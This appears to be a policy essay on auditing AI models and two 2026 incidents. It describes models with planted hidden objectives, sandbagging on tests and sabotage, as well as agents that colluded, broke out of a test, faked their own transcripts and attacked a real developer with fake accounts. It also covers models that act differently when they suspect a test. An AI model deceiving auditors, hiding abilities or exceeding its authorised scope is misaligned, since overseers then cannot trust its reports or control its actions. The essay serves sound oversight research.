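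The interpretability tools had worked by leading the auditor back to the training data that caused the behaviour. An outside auditor may not have that data. The harmful examples may also be extremely rare, or no particular examples may have caused the behaviour. In 2026 Anthropic therefore tested agents that had no training data to search, and gave some of them a new tool called a natural language autoencoder. One copy of the model converts internal activity into a short text, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from that text. Training rewards texts that lead to more accurate reconstructions. Agents with this tool found the motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

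This is good evidence that white-box access can help, although the agents with the new tool still lost at least 85% of the time. The tool also produces false details. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues found that it usually gets the theme right and the details wrong (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Given a text about a historical dynasty, for example, it may name a king whom the text never mentions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) quotes another study's finding that "nearly every" readout contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted.

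An auditor can still use such a tool to find leads, then check them another way. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English question in Russian, the readouts suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then searched the training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

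### Fifty-six models and fourteen behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One copy flattered every user, one favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and one gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing it. They then trained each model not to admit its behaviour, using one of two methods, which made 56 models in all. Before this last step, the models trained on documents admitted their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts. They report that the stricter method cut this to about 2%.

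An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and it could always chat with the model normally. The scoring was generous, since the agent submitted ten guesses at the end of each run and won if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Writing the first words of the model's reply | Black-box | 51.6% |
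| Having the model write the user's messages | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with no chat format | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Altering internal activity to make replies more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best results came when a second AI model wrote a wide variety of prompts for the agent. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, even though it had the access it needed. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have had the audited model continue plain text, it never tried.

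No white-box tool matched the best black-box ones. On the easiest group of models, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strictly not to confess, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. The tool meant to make replies more honest often led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these. In another case, a tool showed internal activity related to competitive programming in a model that cheated on coding tests by writing in the expected answers. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Extra black-box material could also lower the success rate, which fell to 30.9% when the agent received summaries of 50 conversations from another auditing program.

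A good query helped the agent audit the model that favoured Anthropic researchers, while none of the white-box tools did. The agent had the model write users' messages, and many of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff of different AI companies. It found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

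Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues got a similar result in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), using models trained to keep a secret, such as the user's gender. In two of three settings, writing the start of a reply or of a user's message and letting the model continue revealed the secret more than 90% of the time, and white-box tools helped less. One reason is that a model can refuse a direct question without drawing on the secret, so its internal activity during the refusal may contain no trace of it. In an earlier draft, white-box tools had looked unrealistically good on one kind of model because its narrow training had left traces of the secret throughout its internal activity. The tools no longer had this advantage after the researchers mixed unrelated conversations into the training.

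In these experiments, "black-box" access includes more than a chatbot's users get. One example is having the model finish a user's message, which Cywiński and colleagues call a non-standard feature. An auditor offered only the public chat window would be closer to the first row of the table than to the fourth.

White-box tools may also improve. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a trained component that makes a model report behaviours it has learned. The component beat every other method on the same benchmark and got at least some disclosure from 50 of the 56 models. To use it, an auditor would need either the model's weights or a developer willing to attach it.

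### When a model's explanation is false

If a model describes its own behaviour accurately, an auditor has little reason to examine its internals. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 720 small models that made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a particular car. Each model followed a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. A third of the models had learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third to give no explanation, and a third to give a false one. The auditing software was given ten decisions and had to predict the rest.

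| What the auditor had | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Ten decisions and the model's explanations | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Ten decisions and the best white-box tool | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Ten decisions and the knowledge that the rule is a decision tree | 76.3% | 77.1% | 78.5% |

A true explanation helped the auditor more than any white-box tool did, and a false one was worse than no explanation. The best white-box tool, which estimates how much each fact influenced the decision, added four or five points when the auditor had no reliable explanation. Most of the other tools didn't reliably help. They detected which facts the model was reading about, but not which of those facts it was using to decide.

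The last row of the table comes from a simple program that listed decision trees consistent with the ten examples and took a vote among them. It had no access to the model's internals, but when the explanations were false it did about as well as the best white-box tool. Knowing the form of the model's rule made up for the lack of access, much as knowing that the rule is linear does in the critical points protocol, but a chatbot follows no such known rule.

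These comparisons also depend on how the experimenters planted the flaw. *How to train your model organism* (2026) measured how often each model stated its planted bias, and found a correlation of 0.79 between that rate and a black-box auditor's success. A benchmark whose models often state their biases will therefore make querying look effective.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used odd behaviour that models already showed instead of planted flaws. The open model Gemma, for example, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When an AI investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. Changing the prompt was enough to establish that the names had misled the model.

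Karvonen and colleagues then asked other AI models to predict the effect of such changes without making them. Three white-box tools that had helped in earlier games with planted flaws gave no improvement over reading the conversation alone. This gives a reason to doubt that success with planted flaws will carry over to flaws that arise by accident. It doesn't show that the tools are useless for audits, because predicting the effect of a change is a different task from discovering a concealed objective.

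### Models trained to score badly

Querying worked least well on models that concealed an ability. Deliberately underperforming on a test is called sandbagging, and it could make a model look safe if the test measures dangerous skills. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game about sandbagging, run at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body. One team prepared five models. Two scored below their real ability unless the prompt contained a secret trigger, and the other three were harmless.

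The auditing team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, which are simple detectors trained on the models' internal activity. It judged one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and wrote that it would deploy only Cedar, which was sandbagging. The probes pointed to deception in one of the sandbagging models, but they also reacted to harmless habits, such as double negatives, that the other team had planted as distractions. The auditors didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

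The team then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Cedar's scores rose sharply after it trained on a single correct example, and the team raised its estimate that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team also cleared one of the harmless models. But it lowered its estimate for Oak, the other sandbagging model, from 93% to 49%. Oak underperformed only on a hacking test, which the team had run out of time to train it on. The team's final score was two out of five.

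Afterwards, Taylor and colleagues found that training on one correct example from the relevant test restored full performance in both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved harmless models as well, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. This matters less for safety testing, where the tester mainly needs to know what the model can do. The experiment had only one auditing team, which gained both time and access in the second phase. The opposing team trained its models specifically to fool auditors, as a dishonest developer might, so flaws that arise by accident could be easier to find.

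Queries can be enough for an audit when nobody has trained the model to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's own work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated tester produced about 2,100 conversations, and a researcher using them correctly sorted all five models into saboteurs and harmless versions within two hours.

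The tester's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The other two had deleted data or stated their intention in individual conversations, but averaging over thousands of conversations, many with milder misbehaviour, hid this evidence. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. Apple's 2.2 million automated emails could similarly have hidden missed documents.

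### Two positions from 2024

Two papers published before these experiments took positions on how much access an audit needs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that querying alone misses too much. Cywiński and colleagues cite it as a call for white-box access, which they say outside auditors generally do not get before a model's release. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) called black-box access the necessary minimum. A system's outputs are direct evidence about it, while documents may describe it wrongly. Auditors can also try new inputs as often as they like, and they don't need to understand how the system works.

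The two positions are compatible, since a minimum may not be enough. The later experiments support the minimum, because the best tools in the main comparison on AuditBench needed only inputs and outputs. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also says that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice. Cedar is a counterexample, because it behaved differently in the tests than when the trigger was present.

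A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Anthropic's readouts suggested that Claude suspected a test on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the readouts showed this suspicion 16% of the time, but Claude never mentioned it, so an auditor who saw only its outputs would have had no warning. Nobody can check such readings directly, but the signs of suspicion became rarer when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the tests more realistic, as one would expect if the readings were roughly right.

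Casper and colleagues were therefore right that queries can miss serious flaws. But the experiments only modestly support reading a model's internal activity as the remedy. Searching the training data helped auditors more than that in the hidden-objective game, as did training the model in the sandbagging game. An auditor with limited bargaining power should probably ask for those two kinds of access before asking for the weights, at least until white-box tools become more reliable.

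### Why litigants could manage without the weights

Litigants rarely needed a classifier's weights because a lawyer can read a document and recognise that the classifier should have found it. But a general-purpose model may have a concealed tendency that never produces a reply that looks wrong. For example, a model's praise for an Anthropic researcher's essay looks like politeness until someone submits the same essay under another name. If one user in 10,000 mentions working at Anthropic, a random sample of 300 conversations has about a 3% chance of including such a user, and someone reading that conversation would probably see nothing wrong with it. Cywiński and colleagues point out that the replies of their model with secret knowledge of the user's gender don't look wrong either, because replies that suit the user seem merely helpful.

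When a model sandbags, an auditor can see the error but not its cause. Taylor and colleagues asked Cedar to count the musical instruments in a list. It correctly answered 11 with the trigger, but answered 8 without it. The weaker model that Cedar had learned to imitate answered 6. To tell whether the 8 was sandbagging, an auditor needs to know whether Cedar could have done better. A requesting party doesn't need to know this about a classifier, since a missed document is missing whether or not the software could have found it.

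A document classifier can also have a hidden pattern, such as ignoring everything from one mailing list. A large enough sample of the discarded documents will include some of the relevant emails it missed.

Auditing games provide something close to a recall measurement, which auditors otherwise lack because nobody knows how many flaws a real model has. In one of Anthropic's tests, an agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, or 70%, the same figure the Zelis parties chose for documents. But with only ten behaviours, the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 93%, and the score covers only the kinds of flaw that someone thought to plant.

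An auditor who reports that a model is clean should therefore show how well the same methods work on models with known flaws. Someone outside the audit team could mix the real model with altered copies, some harmful and some harmless, and count the flaws the team missed and the harmless copies it wrongly flagged. The auditor should also ask to send the model raw text, to search its training data, and to have a copy trained on a few correct answers to each important test. The developer could do that training itself, or run it in a secure enclave, without handing over the weights.

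## Two investigations of AI incidents in 2026 and who settles disputes over them

The organisers of an auditing game can tell the auditors afterwards whether they were right, but nobody can do that after a real incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The same month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test at Britain's AI Security Institute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the first incident on terms it had agreed with OpenAI. The institute and Anthropic each investigated the second. In both cases, the outside investigators depended on the developer's cooperation and had no judge to turn to if the developer stopped cooperating.

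### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI brought in METR, and on July 29 the two agreed on seven questions. METR would find out which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh question, whether the test itself had encouraged the misconduct. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, then spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

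*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

METR worked almost entirely from records. It had the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included each agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. But it could not prompt the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI said was no longer available to its own researchers either. METR also could not search OpenAI's systems, so it had to ask for each set of data and rely on OpenAI to extract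 it.

The first set of about 285 transcripts was poorly suited to an audit. OpenAI had picked them by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they could not show how many agents had met the others and behaved differently. After METR noted this gap in its draft report, OpenAI invited the researchers back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. In litigation, a requesting party would have had to file a motion to get the second set, and might have lost. METR got it in about two weeks by asking, which is the best argument for cooperative audits in either investigation.

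METR also had a second set of records to check the first against, which requesting parties rarely have. The researchers drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. According to Redwood Research, which also published the report, the agents in the transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant messages. Because many transcripts had small gaps, METR could read only a bit over 90% of the activity.

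This is a test of recall, and the party receiving the records ran it, whereas the producing party runs it under the Zelis protocol. A sample of 100 is a little small to support the claim. If the researchers had traced 98 of the 100 messages, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 93% to nearly 100%. OpenAI also supplied both sets of records, so the comparison could not reveal an agent missing from both. METR thought agents had done only a small part of their communicating elsewhere.

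### Evidence that the agents could change

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some of the recorded results of their own actions, as an experiment. The fakes that METR found were small and obvious, but the researchers could not rule out more convincing ones. Courts punish companies that alter emails before handing them over, but an AI agent can also falsify its own transcript because it expects someone to read it. These agents wrongly believed that the test's scorer would examine their transcripts for cheating.

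The volume of material caused a second problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days, so METR had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR's agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and METR could not rule out that they had lied.

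A litigant in the same position would object at once. No court would let the producing party's own employees decide which of their colleagues' emails the other side should read. METR had practical reasons for using OpenAI's models. It could not have done the work in time without AI, and OpenAI was offering its models free and at unusually high speed. Still, a model from another developer could have reread a random sample of the transcripts, and a large difference between the two readings would have been a warning.

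### What METR could publish

OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work, but kept the right to remove any other non-public information. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased others. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments.

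The report sensibly opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. In a lawsuit, a party that withholds a privileged document must normally list it, and the other side can ask the judge to read it. METR's statement serves the same purpose as that list, but no one could review the removed passages and order OpenAI to restore them.

The statement also can't cover questions that METR had agreed not to ask. OpenAI set the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13. According to OpenAI's conference presentation, agents had been using such message boards in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13. The study excluded both, along with the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its planned repairs, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. An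 outsider deciding whether to trust OpenAI's next model would want to know about these more than the chronology of the attack.

Wijk and colleagues disclose METR's incentives in a footnote. They write that a harsh report might lead developers to stop inviting outside investigators, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions, and the published findings are unflattering enough to make that believable, but a reader cannot tell what a less cautious draft would have included. The plaintiffs' lawyers in *Winfield* and *FTC v. Uber* did not have this worry, because New York City and Uber could not refuse to be sued again.

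### Three dismissals

On October 9, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said an investigation had found breaches of its policies on sensitive information, and called the matter a "breach of trust". The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

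The three disagreed. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, they said they feared that the way the company had talked about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, and they urged it to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told he had been dismissed for how he communicated with METR but got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can be monitored, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

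Nobody outside can judge between these accounts, because OpenAI has not said what information was involved. Both sides may be honestly describing the same events. For example, an employee could have told an investigator something that the employee thought the investigation needed and the employer thought was confidential. The terms of an audit should establish what employees may tell investigators before the first interview takes place.

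Anthropic has agreed to such terms. Earlier in 2026, Claude models that were supposed to be in a simulation without internet access were connected to the real internet by mistake, and Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. These terms are better than OpenAI's on access to staff and on the dates covered, but both companies chose their terms freely, and Anthropic could offer less next time.

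Employees without such permission have little legal protection if they speak to an auditor. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, forbids retaliation against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. But it protects only reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, which leaves out private auditors.

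### The tester's own incident

The second investigation began with a mistake on the auditor's side. The AI Security Institute was testing whether models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network in a hacking exercise. It had deliberately switched on internet access and had the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. On July 28 its security team noticed unusual transfers of data leaving its systems. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute contained the incident within about an hour, then reviewed all 122 runs and found that agents had acted against real people or organisations in ten.

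In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer did not accept it, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes the institute's admission that its choices had "to some degree" enabled the conduct.

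So the institute was investigating a failure of its own as well as one of Anthropic's. The institute had an interest in blaming the model, and Anthropic in blaming the test. They handled this conflict of interest fairly well. They compared findings as they worked, let a few researchers on each side read the full transcripts and a larger group read redacted ones, and published separate reports on October 23. The institute is also giving the transcripts to METR for an independent review.

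### Replaying the attack

Unlike a litigant with an email, the institute could rerun its evidence with one fact changed. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the notes that Mythos 5 was working from just before it submitted the malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue, with another program generating the responses so that nothing reached the real internet. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

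After about four edits, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After 16 edits, it still attacked in every run the institute observed. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Most of the other models behaved similarly, though less consistently. Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and never attacked.

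An auditor who had only interviewed Mythos 5 would have been reassured, because its answers were correct, but those answers did not predict its conduct. Similarly, a producing party's lawyers can describe a sound search in court after running a poor one. Parker relied on New York City's account of its training process in *Winfield*, but the replays are a reason to be wary of relying on a model's account of itself.

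The researchers also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for its claim that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of reasoning they considered clearly invalid. Every instance they found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that it came from training that rewards finishing tasks.

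They could not confirm the suspicion because they had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model. The institute otherwise had unusually good access. It could read the full chain of thought of every model in the study and run the models with the cyber safeguards off. Without the outside-the-box information about training, however, it could describe the failure but not explain it.

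### Where the institute and Anthropic agree and differ

The two organisations agree on most of what happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs that used Mythos 5, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. The institute counts ten such runs, but the figures are consistent because one of the ten involved an OpenAI model. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". After earlier incidents of its own, Anthropic had also found that Mythos 5's reasoning leaned towards treating its targets as simulated.

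Anthropic's later models behaved much better in the institute's tests, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about why. Anthropic may have trained the newer models better, or the newer models may be better at noticing a test. The institute says only that it cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, meaning that the models more reliably do what people intend.

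Which explanation is right matters commercially as well as scientifically, because Anthropic sells the newer models. If the first is right, Anthropic has largely fixed the problem, but if the second is right, customers may still see the old behaviour in situations that don't look like tests.

### Good behaviour in front of the examiner

The evidence comes from a larger experiment in which Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and how often it stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were made up.

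| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that its results were made up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

The two zeros, for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, have different explanations. When Opus 5.5 didn't attack, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack wouldn't work. A more capable model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might have attacked, and OpenAI's next two models did so more often.

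These figures can be too high or too low if a model suspects it is in a test. A model that thinks the people it is dealing with are invented may attack more freely than it would with real people, so GPT-6 Astra's 32% may be too high. If a model thinks its alignment is being tested, it may hold back, and its rate may be too low. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Anthropic models raised it far more often.

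Suppose a model attacks in 60% of the runs in which it doesn't suspect a test, and never attacks when it does. If it suspects a test in 2% of runs, it will attack in about 59% of all runs. If it suspects a test in 95% of runs, it will attack in 3%. Its score improves about twentyfold, even though it is just as likely to attack when it doesn't suspect a test. A model that had really improved could also score 3%, so the score alone would not distinguish the two.

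A model can suspect a test without writing it down, as the readouts of Claude's internal activity suggested, so an auditor who counts only the runs in which the model never mentions a test may include some in which it suspected one. When the institute asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, the model said in 45% of cases that the purpose was at least partly to test alignment, compared with 2% unprompted. Silent suspicion may explain some of that gap, but the question itself probably explains some too, because asking what an exercise is for can make the model suspect a test.

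If the FTC found no errors in Uber's 300 seed documents, it could calculate how many errors might remain, because sampling a document doesn't change it. The calculation assumes that tested items behave like untested ones, which may not be true of a model that recognises tests. A larger sample wouldn't help, because running ten thousand simulated exercises would only measure more precisely how the model behaves in simulated exercises.

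An auditor can put more weight on a failed test than on a passed one. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated. The incident supports this advice, since Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated while attacking that person's project. Records of ordinary use, like the ChatGPT logs in the copyright suits, avoid much of the difficulty of interpreting tests because the model produced them before anyone planned an audit, but they contain few situations as unusual as this incident.

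### When the auditor and the developer disagree

METR's review may support either the institute's caution about the newer models or Anthropic's view, but the other side doesn't have to accept it. Nobody has the authority to order Anthropic to release the training details that might settle the question. The institute tests models by agreement with their developers. By contrast, the American agency that investigates air crashes can subpoena evidence and publish conclusions that an airline cannot edit.

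*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes a four-level scale that runs from a short look at particular systems to continuous verification. METR's six days at OpenAI belong near the bottom of that scale. METR interviewed staff but had no access to the main model or the training process.

The levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves, but they don't give an auditor any power. Unless a law or a contract adopts the scale, the company decides whether to accept the auditor and grant access, no one issues a binding ruling on disputes, and the company, its customers or a regulator decide what consequences a bad result has.

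The laws on the books go further, though in most of them the developer still picks the examiner.

| | Who chooses the auditor | Who can compel access | Who rules on a dispute | After a failed audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | Nobody | Nobody | OpenAI decides |
| European Union | The developer, or the European Commission for its own evaluations | The Commission | The Commission, then the EU's courts | Possible fines, restrictions or recall |
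| California | The developer | Nobody, under the outside-assessment rule | A court, if the attorney general sues | No automatic consequence |
| New York, from January 2027 | The developer | Nobody, under the outside-assessment rule | A court, if the attorney general sues | No automatic consequence |

The EU has the strongest arrangement. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks, and a code of practice explains how to comply. Developers who sign the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also agree to have qualified outsiders test these models. They may skip the outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets the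 Act's requirements.

The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access, including to source code, and fine a company that refuses. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. A company can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. The Commission decides on the basis of its own investigation, so it is not a neutral referee as Peck and Hixson were. But an outside evaluator who is obstructed can report it to the Commission.

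California requires much less. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess both catastrophic risks and its protections against them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't have to give them any particular access. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation if a developer breaks its own published framework or makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but a bad audit is not in itself a violation.

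New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law after amendments negotiated by the governor, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It adds an oversight office within the state's financial regulator and raises penalties to $3 million for repeated violations. Both states mainly require companies to tell the truth about their outside assessments. This resembles the order in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, which required LinkedIn to disclose that it was using TAR but let it keep the results private.

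### Two proposals from Anthropic

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed federal legislation that would require frontier developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators working inside the company. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could block training it considered too risky.

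This would give auditors access by statute, so a developer could no longer end an examination by withdrawing its invitation. After a bad result, the government rather than the developer would decide whether to block the training. A company that objected would presumably go to court, as it can with other federal decisions. Much would still depend on who appoints the evaluators inside the company. If the developer selects and pays them, they will work every day under the pressure that METR described in its footnote.

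A month earlier, Politico had published a confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that evaluators would need no licence under the bill, and that the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The court could settle a dispute over that risk, but not over lesser faults. If an evaluator found serious faults and the developer disputed them, the model could still go on sale unless the government proved such a risk. Because evaluators would need no licence, a developer allowed to choose its own could also look for a lenient one.

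Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic said the wording on this was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten. One defence of a high bar is that a government able to stop a product on slight evidence may use the power against companies it dislikes. That is a good reason to involve a judge but a weaker reason to allow the judge only one remedy, because a court could also order further tests or partial disclosure, as Parker and Hixson did, without stopping the product.

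### Thieves, rivals and friendly inspectors

Developers worry that every outsider with access gives thieves another way in. The institute's incident strengthens this objection, since an auditor's own test environment let a model reach real people. The usual reply is that most audits don't require the auditor to take anything away. METR worked at OpenAI's offices and never held the main model, and the secure enclave that Google DeepMind tried kept the weights from the evaluators. In response to the incident, the institute no longer provides internet access by default in its cyber tests, has tightened its security and now monitors test runs. A law that gives auditors access should hold their security to the same standard as the developer's.

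Trade secrets are harder to handle, because some of what OpenAI removed from METR's report may have been valuable to its rivals. Quotations from a model's raw reasoning could help a competitor train its own model, and details of how OpenAI trained and used the research model might help more. But a company can show its secrets to an auditor without revealing them to competitors. OpenAI let METR read over a thousand unredacted transcripts and restricted only what METR published. A company with something to hide still decides what counts as a secret, so an AI audit needs someone who can overrule it, as van Keulen did with Anthropic in *Concord*.

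People use "regulatory capture" for two different worries. The first is that large companies ask for expensive rules because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, applied the phrase to Amodei's plan. A size threshold addresses much of this worry. California imposes its fullest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a start-up with less doesn't have to publish a framework. The second worry is that a company which drafts a law will draft it to suit its own practices. A threshold doesn't address this, and the bill Politico reported on gave critics some grounds for the suspicion.

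The other worry is that developers will capture the auditors. METR refuses payment, which removes the most obvious pressure, but it needed OpenAI's invitation, data, staff and computing power. It also hopes that OpenAI and other developers will invite it again. A public body can choose auditors and pay them from a levy on the industry, so that no auditor has to please a particular company. Regulators can be captured too, particularly when staff move back and forth between them and the companies they oversee. Publishing the terms of each audit, as METR did, at least lets outsiders see what the developer controlled.

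These two investigations suggest several terms for an auditor's contract. The contract should list the employees who may speak to the auditor and permit them to share confidential information. It should name an outsider to decide disputes over redactions and missing records, and let the auditor publish any question that the developer refused to put in scope. For each test the model passes, the auditor should report how often the model identified it as a possible test. If the developer attributes an improvement to better training, it should have to show the auditor that training.
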